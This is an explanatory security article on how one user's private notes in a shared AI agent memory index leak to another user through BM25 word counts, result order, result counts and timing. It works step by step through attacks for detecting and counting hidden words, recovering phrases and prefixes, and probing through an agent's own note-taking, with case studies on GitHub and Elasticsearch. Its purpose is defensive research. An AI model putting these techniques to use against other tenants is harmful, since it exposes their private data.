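# How one user's private data can shape another's search results in shared AI agent memory

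## How agents share a memory index, and what counts as a leak

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses and carries out actions on someone's behalf. Agent memory is the store of notes, facts and past conversations that the agent searches when it answers or acts. Companies that run agents for many people often keep everyone's memories in one search index and use a permission check to decide which memories each user may receive. Private information can leak even if the check makes no errors. If the system searches everyone's documents before checking permissions, one person's hidden notes can change the order, scores or number of another person's results, and the second person can infer something about the notes from those changes.

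### What an agent stores and when it searches

A language model by itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes memory as the ability to keep information across interactions, organise it and recall it selectively. Researchers often classify what is stored using terms from human memory. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory for Long-Context Question Answering* (2025) uses three of them: semantic memory holds facts, procedural memory holds ways of doing a task, and episodic memory holds particular past events. Any of these can be confidential, such as a client's name (semantic), a firm's method for pricing bids (procedural) or a conversation about a diagnosis (episodic).

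A stored memory is usually small. *RedMem-Store* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the memories at RedNote, a social network with 400 million users, as short texts that each belong to one user. Each text is stored with some metadata, such as type and date, and an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the text so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Services for businesses record more. MemClaw, the memory service described in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), also records which agent wrote the memory, who may see it, which older memory it replaces and which tenant it belongs to. A tenant is a user, team or customer that shares a system with others but whose data should be kept separate.

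Most people who use agent memory never type a search, because the agent searches for them. In the general scheme described by the survey *From Storage to Experience* (2026), the agent receives an observation at each step, such as a new message, retrieves relevant memories, and chooses an action based on its instructions, the observation and the memories. In AIM, a framework from Microsoft, a language model first sorts every message by whether it calls for creating, reading, updating or deleting a memory, or for none of these. In an example from *AIM* (Johnson, Kumankumah and colleagues, 2026), a user mentions a move to San Francisco and asks for dinner tips, which triggers both a write and a search. Other designs skip the sorting. For example, *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) proposes attaching memory to hooks in the agent software, so that recall always happens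 before the agent acts and storage always happens after.

Tian and colleagues write the search as Retrieve(u, q, F, k). It returns the k best matches for query q among user u's memories that satisfy a filter F, such as a memory type or a range of dates. The application then places the text of those memories in the model's prompt, next to the user's request.

### Why many tenants end up in one index

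Giving each tenant a separate index keeps their data apart and works at small scale, but is impractical at RedNote's. Tian and colleagues tried it with Qdrant, a widely used database for embeddings. For users with ten memories or fewer, who make up 73% of the user base, separate collections took up 8,327 times as much disk space as the memories in them. A single machine ran out of file handles at roughly 10,000 collections. Extrapolating to 40 million users, the team estimated that separate collections would need 7.4 billion files, compared with 567,000 for a shared collection of the same size.

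Enterprise operators face a milder version of the same problem. *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) points out that if every tenant has its own vector store, model endpoint and tool configuration, costs rise with the number of tenants rather than with use. Some operators also want users to share some memories. AIM labels each memory private or public so that one employee's agent can learn of a team deadline from another's, and a single index makes this sharing easy.

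Sharing a collection can also make each search read more data. When Tian and colleagues enlarged a shared collection from 400,000 to 400 million users, the average query read 25.4 times as much data from disk, although the users in the test and their memories stayed the same. They built a new storage engine that packs everyone's data into shared disk pages but gives each user separate keyword statistics and a separate path to the data. Mem0 and MemOS, the popular memory frameworks they discuss, instead rely on general-purpose vector databases, where the practical choice is still between one collection per user and one collection for all.

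### One query through the pipeline

Suppose Alice and Bob work for the same company and use the same agent. Alice has four notes, including one that mentions a project named Apollo and another that mentions a project named Beta. Bob has twenty private notes, all about one of the two projects. Bob's notes are hidden documents for Alice, meaning that they are in the index she searches but she doesn't have permission to read them. This example is based on one in *Entity-Collision* (Deng, 2026), which used it to show that private notes could reorder another user's results in Engram, an open-source memory system.

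Alice asks the agent to bring up her notes before a meeting, and the agent sends the query "notes" to the memory system. Systems differ in which steps they include, but a full pipeline runs roughly like this:

1. Keyword search scores every note that contains a query word and keeps the best few dozen.

2. Embedding search turns the query into an embedding and fetches the notes whose embeddings lie closest. Large indexes do this approximately, by moving along a graph of neighbouring embeddings, because a comparison with every note would take too long.

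3. Some systems then expand the query. They treat the results so far as a first pass, pick out words or names that keep turning up near the top, add them to the query and search again.

4. Fusion merges the keyword list and the embedding list, which together form the candidate pool, into one ranking.

5. A reranker reorders the pool with further information. In AIM a language model gives each candidate a relevance score between 0 and 1, and the system averages it with a recency score scaled between the oldest and the newest candidate.

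6. The permission filter removes every note that Alice may not read.

7. The application puts the top few remaining notes into the prompt, and the model writes its answer.

Applying the permission filter this late is called post-filtering. By the time the filter runs, Bob's twenty notes have already passed through five steps. Pre-filtering checks permissions first, so only documents Alice may read enter the count, the ranking and the cut-off. Espiritu and Cash (2026), in *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, write post-filtering as P(Q(D)), which means running the query Q on all the data D and then applying the user's policy P. Pre-filtering is Q(P(D)). Both orders return the same documents if Q accepts or rejects each document separately, as with the condition "written after March". The results can differ if Q compares documents with one another, as it does when ranking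 them.

AIM uses pre-filtering. Johnson and colleagues define a predicate V(u, m), which is true if memory m is public or belongs to user u, and apply it inside the vector index so that other people's private memories never become candidates. Espiritu and Cash describe post-filtering, which removes forbidden results after the search, as the typical design for fine-grained access control in databases. The reason is mostly speed. PostgreSQL, a relational database, can force the policy to run first, but then it often cannot use its indexes and has to scan the whole table. Its developers therefore allowed a set of simple operators, including equality and comparison, to run before the policy. Some vector stores cannot apply a permission filter during the search at all. In that case, Arceo and Narsing accept post-filtering as safe against returning other tenants' text, but warn that it loses results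 in large collections, where other tenants' documents fill the result list and are then removed.

Two formulas from this pipeline matter for everything that can go wrong in it. Keyword search generally uses BM25, of which Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, give the standard account. In a common form, the score of document d for query q is a sum over the query words t:

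BM25(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) × tf(t, d) × (k₁ + 1) / (tf(t, d) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |d| / avgdl))

IDF(t) = ln(1 + (N − df(t) + 0.5) / (df(t) + 0.5))

Here tf(t, d) is the number of times the word t occurs in d, |d| is the length of d in words, and avgdl is the average length of the documents in the index. N is the number of documents in the index, and df(t), the document frequency, is the number of them that contain t. IDF, the inverse document frequency, falls as df rises, so rare words count for more. The constant k₁, often 1.2, limits how much repeating a word can raise the score, and b, often 0.75, sets how strongly long documents are penalized. Only tf and |d| describe the document being scored, while N, df and avgdl are computed over the whole index, which ordinarily includes Bob's notes as well as Alice's when the index is shared.

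BM25 scores and embedding distances come on different scales, which makes them awkward to add. Reciprocal rank fusion, or RRF, avoids the difficulty by using ranks alone. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, found that the merged ranking consistently beat the individual rankings that went into it. PyTerrier's *Result Fusion*, part of the documentation of a toolkit for search research, gives the score of a document as a sum over the rankings r:

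RRF(d) = Σ 1 / (c + rank of d in r)

The constant c reduces the advantage of the top places. A common value is 60, which a team from the Technion used for a run in NIST's *Round 1 results*. With that value, a note that comes first in one list and third in the other scores 1/61 + 1/63, or 0.032266, while a note that comes second in both scores 2/62, or 0.032258. Because the margins are so small, a change of one place in one list is often enough to swap two results.

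### Direct leaks and side-channels

A direct leak occurs when the system returns Bob's text to Alice. This happens easily without permission checks, because a search engine ranks by relevance and the most relevant document may belong to someone else. Arceo and Narsing sent probing queries to a shared store that had no permission checks and got another tenant's data in 98–100% of cases. With access control, the leakage disappeared.

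In a side-channel leak, Alice receives only her own documents, but the results still reveal something about Bob's. Suppose she searches for "notes" and gets her four notes back. Her Apollo note ranks above her Beta note if Bob has been writing about Apollo, and below it if he has been writing about Beta, so she can learn from the order which project he works on. Such a search is a presence test, meaning that a user can learn from its outcome whether some chosen content exists in hidden documents. One test reveals little, often a single yes or no, but Espiritu and Cash showed that an attacker with flexible enough queries can combine such answers to reconstruct whole hidden records.

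The usual security tests do not check whether one user's private data changes the order of another's search results. MUMBench, the benchmark that Johnson and colleagues released with AIM, checks that private memories never reach the wrong user, even under hostile queries. Arceo and Narsing measured cross-tenant leakage through retrieval and explicitly excluded timing and cache side-channels from their threat model. Both choices are reasonable for what the teams set out to measure, but a test that only searches Alice's results for Bob's words will pass a system in which Bob's words determine the order of those results.

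### Invariance

What Alice should be able to count on is that hidden documents make no difference to her. Write D for the complete store, R(u, D) for the documents in D that user u may read, and f(u, q, D) for everything that u can observe after sending query q. A memory system has invariance if, for every user u, every query q and every pair of stores D and D′:

if R(u, D) = R(u, D′), then f(u, q, D) = f(u, q, D′)

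In the example, D holds Alice's four notes and twenty of Bob's about Apollo, while D′ holds the same four notes and twenty of Bob's about Beta. A third store might hold only Alice's notes. Her results must be identical in all three.

Under this definition, Alice's output depends only on the documents she can read. An engineer can test each step of the pipeline by asking whether it would give the same result if the hidden documents had never been on the disk. Pre-filtering in the full sense passes this test, but a search that considers only Alice's notes as candidates fails if it takes N, df and avgdl from the whole index, even though many people would call it pre-filtered.

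Alice may read Bob's public notes, so they belong to R(u, D) and may change her results by any amount. Some outputs, especially running time, vary by chance, so invariance requires their probability distributions to be equal, not their individual measurements. All other outputs must match exactly, so a change in the sixth decimal place of a score breaks invariance, whether or not anyone could exploit it.

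The idea comes from computer security, where Goguen and Meseguer (1982) named it noninterference in *Security Policies and Security Models*. One group of users does not interfere with another if what the first group does with certain commands has no effect on what the second can see. Formally, if the first group's uses of those commands are deleted from any sequence of commands and the machine is rerun from the start, each user in the second group must get the same output as before. For example, if creating, changing and deleting a file that did not exist at the start must not interfere with user u, the system must always report to u that the file does not exist, whatever anyone has done to it. SRI, where both worked, credits the theory with giving military multilevel security policies a formal footing.

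When Goguen and Meseguer's definition is applied to agent memory, the first group is Bob, the second group is Alice, and the commands are those that store private notes. This definition covers more than invariance of search because it compares histories of commands rather than the contents of stores. Memory systems often merge or discard duplicates when they save something. If one of Bob's private notes causes the system to discard a new note of Alice's, the set of documents she can read has changed. Goguen and Meseguer's definition covers this case, but invariance of search does not, because it holds those documents fixed.

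Following Goguen and Meseguer, both definitions exclude what Alice infers from information she is authorised to have. If a public note lists Bob as a member of the Apollo team, Alice can learn his project from the note without any leak through the search pipeline.

How much invariance demands depends on what f includes. Five kinds of output belong in it:

- The membership of the list. Bob's notes can push one of Alice's out of a candidate pool of fixed size before the filter runs.

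- The order of the results, as with Apollo and Beta.

- The scores, if the interface returns them. These can shift while the order stays the same, so they give away more than the order does.

- The number of results. If Alice has plenty of matching notes, asks for ten and receives three, something occupied the other seven places.

- The time the search takes.

A post-filtered search can return exactly the right documents and still reveal hidden data through its response time. Espiritu and Cash explain that a PostgreSQL query takes roughly the time to find the matching rows in the whole table plus the time to check the policy on each match. If nothing matches, the policy-checking time is close to zero. If a hidden row matches, the database checks it, rejects it and returns the same empty list slightly later. Dar, Hershcovitch and Morrison, whose method Espiritu and Cash build on, used this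 delay to test whether a hidden row was present. They ran each query ten times and compared the fastest time with the midpoint between the times of two reference queries, one known to match no row and one known to match a single row.

### Who the attacker is

The attacker in Espiritu and Cash's threat model is a legitimate user who chooses her own queries and sees the filtered results. She may also be able to add her own records. She knows in general what kind of data the system holds, but has no statistics about its contents. The permission check works as designed, and she cannot access the raw storage or alter anyone else's records. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also lists probing queries as a way to attack systems that feed retrieved documents to a language model.

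How much such a user sees depends on how she reaches the index. A developer who calls a memory service directly gets the ranked list, sometimes with scores, and can time each call. Espiritu and Cash also consider users who reach the database only through an application, as most people who talk to an agent do. The model writes the query, and Alice sees only an answer based on the top few notes. This makes the search results harder to infer, and it probably hides small differences in search time, since a model takes far longer to write a reply than an index takes to search. Alice can still learn something about which notes were returned and in what order. If only one note fits into the prompt, the answer will usually show which one it was, and she can also ask the agent to list what it found.

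Agents with memory also make it unusually easy to write to the index, because they store what users tell them. A user of an ordinary search engine may have no way to add documents. Alice can tell her agent two things that differ in a single word, Apollo in one and Beta in the other, then ask for her notes and see which comes first. AIM includes a guard that blocks messages trying to elicit another user's private information, but it would probably not block Alice's request, because she asks only for her own notes.

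## How word counts over everyone's documents change one user's ranking

Bob's notes can change the order of Alice's in keyword search, the first step of the pipeline. Three values in the BM25 formula (N, df and avgdl) are normally calculated from all documents, including those Alice can't see, so every one of her scores depends partly on what other people have stored.

### What each figure gives away

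BM25 needs these figures because rarity and length are relative. A match on "meeting" means less among an office's notes than among recipes, and a 30-word note can be long in one collection and short in another. Counting over everyone's documents is practical because an engine can compute system-wide word weights ahead of time, whereas separate weights for every user would take too much storage (Büttcher and Clarke, 2005, *A Security Model for Full-Text File System Search in Multi-User Environments*). Other people's documents may also make the weights more accurate, which matters to a user with only four notes (Wang, Grubbs and colleagues, *Side-Channel Attacks on Shared Search Indexes*).

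Document frequency (df) is the most revealing of the three. If Alice has one note with the word "apollo" and df is 51, the other 50 documents containing it are hidden from her. She can subtract her own documents from N to get the number that other people have stored, and repeated measurements show when they add more. The average length reveals little by itself, but multiplying it by N gives the total number of words in the index. If N rises from 1,000 to 1,001 while the average rises from 50 words to 51, someone has stored a document of 1,051 words.

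BM25 doesn't print any of these figures, so Alice has to work them out from her own results.

### Working out the counts from scores

Büttcher and Clarke studied desktop search on computers with several users. Of the five search tools they examined, only Apple's Spotlight used one system-wide index for all users and then removed files a user could not read from the results. They called a search result inconsistent with a user's view of the file system if any aspect of it, such as the order of the files, depends on the content of files the user cannot read. They showed that ranked search with post-filtering violates this consistency requirement, which is close to the invariance requirement.

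Wang and colleagues give the simplest form of the argument. Alice writes two notes, one containing only the word of interest, "apollo", and the other only a random string nobody else uses. She then searches for each term. The notes have the same length and each contains its term once, so their scores can differ only through document frequency (df). If the apollo note scores lower, hidden documents contain "apollo".

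The original version goes further and computes how many. Büttcher and Clarke use log(N/df) as the word weight, which is slightly simpler than the IDF given earlier. The attacker creates four files: two that contain the same random word, one that contains a second random word, and one that contains the word of interest. Apart from one of the first pair, which repeats its word, each file is a single word long. The calculation then runs as follows:

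1. The first random word has a df of 2 and the second has a df of 1. Call the scores of the one-word files that contain them s₁ and s₂. Because the files have the same length, everything except the word weights cancels, and s₁/s₂ = log(N/2) / log(N).

2. Solving for N gives N = 2^(s₂ / (s₂ − s₁)). If s₁ is 90% of s₂, for example, the exponent is 10 and the index holds 1,024 files.

3. With N known, the formula for s₂ has only one unknown left, the average length.

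4. A search for the word of interest gives a third score, s₃, in which the only unknown is df. If s₃ is 70% of s₂, then log(N/df) is 70% of log(N), and df = 1,024^0.3 = 8. One of the eight files is the attacker's own, so seven hidden files contain the word.

The attack can be done with three one-word searches, but the attacker must know the exact ranking formula, and the index must change little between searches. According to Wang and colleagues, Büttcher and Clarke didn't try the attack on Spotlight because they didn't know its formula. The simple comparison needs only a formula that gives a word less weight as it becomes more common, and every ranking formula in use that Wang and colleagues knew of does this.

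### The order is enough

An obvious defence is to return the list without the scores. It fails because the word weights also determine the order.

Suppose Alice has four notes. One is 10 words long and mentions Apollo, one is 12 words long and mentions Beta, and the other two mention neither. She searches for "apollo beta", and the engine returns notes that contain either word. To simplify the arithmetic, this example keeps the average length at 10 words throughout, with k₁ = 1.2 and b = 0.75. The Apollo note's score is the IDF of "apollo". The Beta note is two words longer than average, so its score is 0.92 times the IDF of "beta".

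If Alice is alone in the index, N is 4 and each word occurs in one note, so both IDFs are ln(1 + 3.5/1.5), or 1.20, and the shorter Apollo note comes first. Bob's notes change this, although Alice never sees them:

| Bob's hidden notes | IDF of "apollo" | IDF of "beta" | Score of Apollo note | Score of Beta note | First result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.11 | Apollo |
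| 1 with "apollo" | 0.88 | 1.39 | 0.88 | 1.28 | Beta |
| 50 with "apollo" | 0.07 | 3.60 | 0.07 | 3.33 | Beta |
| 50 with "beta" | 3.60 | 0.07 | 3.60 | 0.06 | Apollo |

With 50 Apollo notes from Bob, 51 of the 54 documents contain "apollo", so the word has almost no weight in the ranking. "Beta" occurs in only one and has a large weight. A single Apollo note from Bob is enough to swap the results. Alice made the Beta note slightly longer so that it would come second if nobody else used either word. If it comes first, more hidden notes contain "apollo" than "beta". She can make the test cleaner by replacing "beta" with a random string, since no hidden note will contain that.

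Other users' documents can still affect Alice's ranking when a search requires both words to match. Alice can write one note that has "apollo" twice and "beta" once, and another of the same length with the counts reversed. The note that repeats whichever word is rarer across everyone's documents ranks first.

In a search for a single word, the IDF multiplies every score by the same amount and cannot change the order. The average length still can. Say note X contains the word twice in 30 words, and note Y contains it once in 5. Leaving out the IDF and the factor k₁ + 1, which are the same for both, a note's score is:

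tf / (tf + 1.2 × (0.25 + 0.75 × |d| / avgdl))

When the average note is 10 words long, Y outscores X 0.57 to 0.40, because BM25 penalizes X heavily for being three times as long as the average. When the average is 100 words, both notes count as short, the penalty nearly disappears, and X outscores Y 0.78 to 0.74 because it contains the search word twice. If Alice's four notes average 10 words, Bob can cause this change by storing 50 notes of about 107 words each, even if none of them contains the word she searched for.

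The two notes swap places when the average document length is exactly 60 words. Alice can change that threshold by rewriting note X. If Y stays at 5 words, the threshold is 30 less than three times the length of X in words. In a large index, where her own edits barely affect the average, a handful of searches with different versions of X would let her estimate it to within a few words.

A change in N alone can also change the order. Suppose Alice has ten notes, all of average length. One contains "passport", five contain "Monday" and five contain "lunch", with one note containing both "Monday" and "lunch". She searches for all three words. When the index holds only her notes, the passport note outscores the Monday lunch note by 1.99 to 1.39, because "passport" is much rarer than the other two words. Now Bob adds 90 notes of the same length that contain none of the three words. Each search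 word becomes rarer relative to the index, which raises its weight. The Monday lunch note gains from both of its words, so it now leads by 5.82 to 4.21.

So each of the three figures can change the order of Alice's results while her notes and her query stay the same. Büttcher and Clarke showed that an attacker who may create up to 2,000 files can also use the order to measure df, sometimes exactly. The attacker creates one file that contains only the word of interest and 1,000 that each contain only the same random word, then searches for both words. The files are equally long, so their order depends only on which word occurs in fewer files. If the single file comes first, at most 1,000 files contain the word of interest. The attacker then changes the number of files with the random word, halving the range of possible answers each time, and finds the exact count after about ten searches.

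For more common words, the attacker compares pairs of words. A thousand files each contain the same two random words, and one file contains the word of interest and a third random word. The attacker starts with 1,000 other files containing the third word and deletes them until the single file ranks ahead of the thousand. Because scores are sums of logarithms that depend on df, this happens when df for the word of interest times df for the third word falls below 1,000². If the true count is 11,000, the method narrows it to between 10,990 and 11,111.

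A thousand notes is a lot to dictate to an agent, and a memory service may limit how fast a user can add them. The presence test is a more realistic threat, since it needs only two notes and one search.

### From counts to content

Büttcher and Clarke consider it a major problem if a user can learn how many documents contain a given word. They give the example of an industrial spy who knows that a company is developing a new chemical process. The spy tracks how many files mention each compound that might be involved, and after a while can tell which ones the company uses. Two accomplices can also use the counts to pass messages. One writes files containing an agreed word and the other watches the ranking, so no log records that anyone opened a forbidden file.

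The counts do not show whose documents they come from, so the count for a common word reveals almost nothing about Bob in an index with thousands of users. But if Alice shares the index only with Bob, every document hidden from her is his. Rare strings are revealing even in a large index, because a customer number or the code name of an unannounced product may occur in only one team's notes.

The leak is much worse if the engine gives each phrase its own document frequency. Büttcher and Clarke explain that an attacker who knows three consecutive words of a hidden file can then try every possible fourth word until the count shows that some file contains the longer phrase, and then move on to the fifth. In principle, the attacker can recover the whole file this way. It might take a very long time, though Büttcher and Clarke note that a simple language model that predicts the next word would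 speed it up. An attacker who reaches the index only through an agent would also have to get the agent to send exact phrases, which many memory systems may not allow.

### Which engines count everyone's documents

Engram, the memory system that Deng studied, stores its text in FTS5, the search module of SQLite, a small database that runs inside an application. In the FTS5 manual, N is the total number of rows in the table, df is the number of rows that contain the query phrase, and avgdl is the average document length across the table. FTS5 fixes k₁ at 1.2 and b at 0.75. The formula doesn't account for who owns a row, so if one table holds everyone's notes, adding a condition such as "owner = Alice" to the query removes Bob's rows from the output but still counts his notes in N, df and avgdl. FTS5 also computes df for phrases as well as single words, which the phrase attack requires.

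In the Apollo example, the search has to be written as "apollo OR beta" because FTS5 by default returns only notes that contain all the query words. FTS5's IDF also lacks the added 1 inside the logarithm, so it would become negative for very common words. The code in SQLite's *Add tests and fixes for bm25() function* (2014) prevents this by setting the weight to 0.000001 for any word found in at least half of the rows. With Bob's 50 Apollo notes, "apollo" gets that minimum weight and "beta" gets 3.57, so the Beta note still comes first. The minimum hides some information because once half the rows contain a word, further notes with that word no longer lower its weight. It has no effect on rare words, which are the ones most worth looking for.

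Elasticsearch, a search engine built on the Lucene library, also counts hidden documents. Its document-level security feature limits which documents each user can access, but according to the documentation from its developer, Elastic, the feature does not affect the global index statistics used for scoring. In an older version of the page, *Security limitations*, Elastic warned that a restricted user could "count how many inaccessible documents contain a given term".

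Wang and colleagues confirmed the effect on their own installation of Elasticsearch 2.3.4. Acting as a tenant named Alice, they stored a document containing a unique word and recorded its score. Acting as a second tenant, Bob, they then added a document with the same word. The score of Alice's document fell, and it kept falling as they added more. It returned to its original value after they deleted Bob's documents. The same happened with both standard ways of separating tenants, a filter on the tenant's name in each query and an alias with the filter built in. Both restrict which documents can match, but the engine still counts everyone's documents when it computes scores.

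MySQL 5.6 behaved the same way, as did five hosted search services, four of them built on Elasticsearch. Wang and colleagues found no sign of the leak in PostgreSQL, Couchbase, crate.io, Searchify or Google App Engine, apparently because those systems used separate indexes for different tenants. The versions they tested are now old, but in 2026 Espiritu and Cash could still exploit corpus-wide statistics in both Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, a related engine.

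In large systems, the word counts may cover only part of the index. Elasticsearch splits a big index into separate pieces called shards, which may sit on different machines, and Wang and colleagues describe scoring as using only the documents in the same shard. Bob's notes then affect Alice's scores only if some of his share a shard with some of hers. On the live services the researchers examined, deleted documents also seemed to stay in the counts until a background process removed them, so Alice's ranking could depend on notes Bob had already deleted.

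Vector databases with built-in keyword search must also choose which documents to count over, since any formula with an IDF needs such a set. Putting a tenant label on each record doesn't determine which set is used. RedNote's storage engine keeps separate keyword statistics for each user, which removes this leak. If a product's documentation doesn't specify the set, an operator can repeat the Elasticsearch experiment by adding a matching document as a second tenant and checking whether the first tenant's score changes.

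The effect on order is easy to overlook, as Engram shows. After a series of fixes, its FTS5 scores still use N, df and avgdl from the whole table. Deng acknowledges this but considers it harmless, because Engram removes Bob's notes from the keyword list, renumbers the rest, and passes only each note's rank to the fusion step. But renumbering keeps Alice's notes in the order that the global figures produced, so if Bob's notes put Beta ahead of Apollo, Beta stays ahead. Deng's tests found Alice's order and fused scores unchanged under three versions of Bob's notes. However, a test can easily miss this effect, because a swap requires either several query words with different document frequencies or notes of different lengths.

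The paper also describes Engram's scoring in two ways. In the appendix on access control, the fusion uses only ranks, but in the methods section it is a weighted sum of embedding similarity and the BM25 score, rescaled from 0 to 1 across the candidates. If the second description is right, Bob's notes can change the final ranking even when the keyword order stays the same, because they change the gaps between the scores of Alice's notes after rescaling.

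## What the word-count leak has revealed in search engines

Büttcher and Clarke described the word-count leak in 2005. In 2017 Wang and colleagues became, as far as they knew, the first to exploit it on a working service. They tried their method, STRESS (Search Text RElevance Score Side channel), on GitHub and two smaller services. The attacker had to guess a whole word before STRESS could confirm that it appeared in hidden documents. In 2026 Espiritu and Cash removed that limit in a laboratory test, recovering hidden words letter by letter and piecing together long passages of private emails.

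### From leaky engines to live services

Developers using an engine with the leak, such as Elasticsearch, can keep it out of their applications by giving each customer a separate index, but prices discouraged this. Swiftype, one of the five hosted services in which Wang and colleagues had found the leak, charged $299 a month for a single index and $999 for up to three, so a developer with hundreds of customers had good reason to put all their data in one index.

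A live service also puts obstacles in an attacker's way that a test installation does not:

- The ranking formula is usually secret. Some services also adjusted scores for how recently someone had touched a document, or for the order of the words in the query.

- Scores never settle, because other people keep adding and deleting documents. On nearly every repetition, the same search returned a slightly different score.

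- The service decides which shard, or piece of the index, a new document goes to. It doesn't tell the user, so an attacker can't know whose documents affect her scores.

- Because deletion is slow to affect the counts, an attacker who tests a word, deletes the test document and later lands on the same shard can mistake the leftover for somebody else's data.

- Services limit how often and how much a user may search. GitHub allowed 5,000 searches an hour, with at most 128 bytes per query, and a new document usually took up to a minute to affect the scores.

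- Engines split text at hyphens and other punctuation. A hyphenated account number becomes several short numbers, each of which is likely to exist elsewhere.

Comparing two scores deals with the first two obstacles. The attacker writes one document that contains both the word of interest and a long random string, instead of the two notes used in the simple presence test. Both scores then come from the same document on the same shard, so the secret parts of the formula affect them about equally.

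A hidden match lowered the word's score by much more than the score's usual variation. On GitHub, a word scored about 9.04 if it occurred in one document on a shard and about 8.84 if it occurred in two. The score of an unchanged document varied by only a few ten-thousandths over a minute of repeated searches. Larger jumps occasionally occurred, probably when the engine merged parts of its index, so the team repeated a test before accepting that two documents shared a shard.

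An attacker can use the same comparison to locate shards. If she puts one random string in two of her own documents and its score falls, the documents are on the same shard. By repeating this with new documents, she can eventually place one on every shard. She then no longer needs to create and delete test documents at random, so slow deletion no longer skews her results.

### What the attack found on GitHub

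GitHub's first code search covered only public code, so, as GitHub (2021) points out, it did not have to control who could see what. GitHub's *A Whole New Code Search* (2013) announced a move to Elasticsearch, after which users could also search the private repositories they had access to. Wang and colleagues found that public and private repositories shared the same indexes. An attacker with a free account and only public files could therefore test for words in other people's private code.

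To avoid learning anything about real customers, the team set up its own victim accounts and planted random 16-letter strings that nobody else was likely to have stored.

To find the shards, the team created 1,026 repositories over 104 hours, which landed on 191 different shards. They stopped after 100 repositories in a row had landed on shards they had already found. If GitHub had 200 shards, a run like that would happen only about 1% of the time, so they had probably found nearly all of them.

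In a controlled test, the attack checked a victim's document for 50 random words that had been planted there and 50 that had not. Over 50 runs, it identified every planted word and raised no false alarms. Finding the shard that held the document took 19 minutes on average.

That result shows that the comparison could cope with GitHub's noise. But a match could still mislead an attacker looking for a real secret, because a stranger may have stored the same string. To estimate how often this happens, Wang and colleagues tested random strings of various lengths on three shards. Nearly every string of four or five characters was already there. Matches were still fairly common at eight characters, fell below 0.5% at nine, and disappeared at eleven. Strings of digits produced more false positives than strings of letters.

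On a service of GitHub's size, a positive test for "apollo" would have meant nothing. The attack was useful against strings that are too long to occur by chance but have few enough possible values for an attacker to try them all. Wang and colleagues' examples are phone numbers, US social security numbers written without hyphens, and fairly strong passwords from a list of known ones. Cryptographic keys are safe from this kind of guessing because they have far too many possible values to try.

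Wang and colleagues also considered an attacker who already knows the bank's prefix and the last four digits of a credit card number, which leaves about a million possibilities. They estimate that one account could test 120,000 words a day on one shard, and conclude that it could find the missing digits in under a day. At that rate, however, testing every possibility would take more than eight days, though the attack would still be practical.

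The scores also revealed how many documents contained a word. The researchers measured the scores of words with known document counts, fitted a logarithmic curve, and used it to estimate counts between 0 and 999. The estimates were off by fewer than three documents on average. An attacker who knows an identifier that a company puts in all its source files could use these estimates to track how many private files the company has.

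### Orchestrate.io, Xen.do and the order of results

Orchestrate.io was a hosted database for web and mobile applications. The team found 50 shards there in 12 hours and again identified every planted word without a false alarm. Chance matches became rare at a shorter string length than on GitHub, with only one to three matches at each length from seven to nine characters. This is probably because the shards held less text, or text of a different kind.

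Xen.do let people search their Gmail, Dropbox, Salesforce and other accounts from one place. All sources used the same set of shards, so a word in one customer's email could change the score of a file in another customer's cloud storage. Agents that store notes from a user's mail, documents and chats would mix sources in a similar way. The Xen.do results are limited because the researchers had only a 30-day trial and a new document often took 20 to 30 minutes to enter the index. They found four shards and could estimate small counts to within one or two documents, but they describe this as a preliminary assessment.

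All these attacks used the scores, but the researchers also tried GitHub's website, which displayed only a ranked list. They wrote two documents on the same shard, one with the word of interest and one with a random string, and searched for both words at once. The two results kept their order while the victim's document was empty, and swapped places when the researchers added the word to it.

The same test failed on Orchestrate.io because its ranking formula weighted query words by their order. The formula blocked the test only by accident, and the score-based attack still worked there. The order-only evidence from live services is therefore limited to one brief success and one failure. But the success came from a large service with ordinary ranking, and it agrees with the arithmetic of the Apollo and Beta example.

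### What the services changed

Xen.do removed scores from its search results as soon as the researchers reported the problem. This stopped the attack based on scores, but not necessarily one based on the order of results. Orchestrate.io's owner, CenturyLink, announced that the service would close in March 2017. GitHub passed the report to Elastic, which ran GitHub's search. Elastic suggested several workarounds, including a separate index for each tenant, but acknowledged that this could cost too much in a large deployment.

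GitHub later replaced its website's search engine with Blackbird, which it wrote specifically for code (GitHub, 2023). Before a search reaches the index, Blackbird restricts it to public repositories and private ones the user may read. It checks permissions again before returning the results. The initial restriction keeps other people's private files out of the matching step, but GitHub doesn't explain how Blackbird calculates scores. If the formula uses word counts from all repositories, the order of results could still depend on code the user can't read.

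The programming interface, which the STRESS team used for most of its tests, has also become slower to attack. GitHub announced in *Changes to the code search API* (2023) that every code search would require a login and that users could make 10 a minute. At that rate, a million guesses on one shard would take 69 days with a single account. According to GitHub's *Searching code*, the interface still uses the older search's syntax, so it may not run on Blackbird. The sample response in GitHub's *REST API endpoints for search* includes a score of 1, but a sample can't show whether real scores vary with hidden files.

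GitHub said it built the new engine for speed and better code search, not because of the leak. Espiritu and Cash, one of whom had worked on STRESS, write that there is no evidence GitHub patched its system in response to the attack.

### How autocomplete reveals words the attacker hasn't guessed

The STRESS method tests complete words, so it can't find a random password of ten lower-case letters, which has about 141 trillion possible values. Espiritu and Cash found that autocomplete in Elasticsearch and OpenSearch lets an attacker test the beginnings of words instead. She can check whether any hidden word begins with "a", then whether any begins with "aa" or "ab", and so on, recovering one password in about 260 tests.

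Autocomplete has to search before the user finishes typing. When someone enters "project ap", the engine expands "ap" into indexed words that begin with it, such as "apollo", "apple" and "april", and looks for "project" followed by any of them. By default it uses the first 50 in alphabetical order. These words come from the shared index, so they include some that occur only in hidden documents.

Hiding those documents from the results doesn't undo the expansion, because the expanded words also enter the score. For a search made up of a first word f and a prefix p, the part of the score that matters here is:

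IDF(f) + Σ IDF(w), summed over the indexed words w that begin with p

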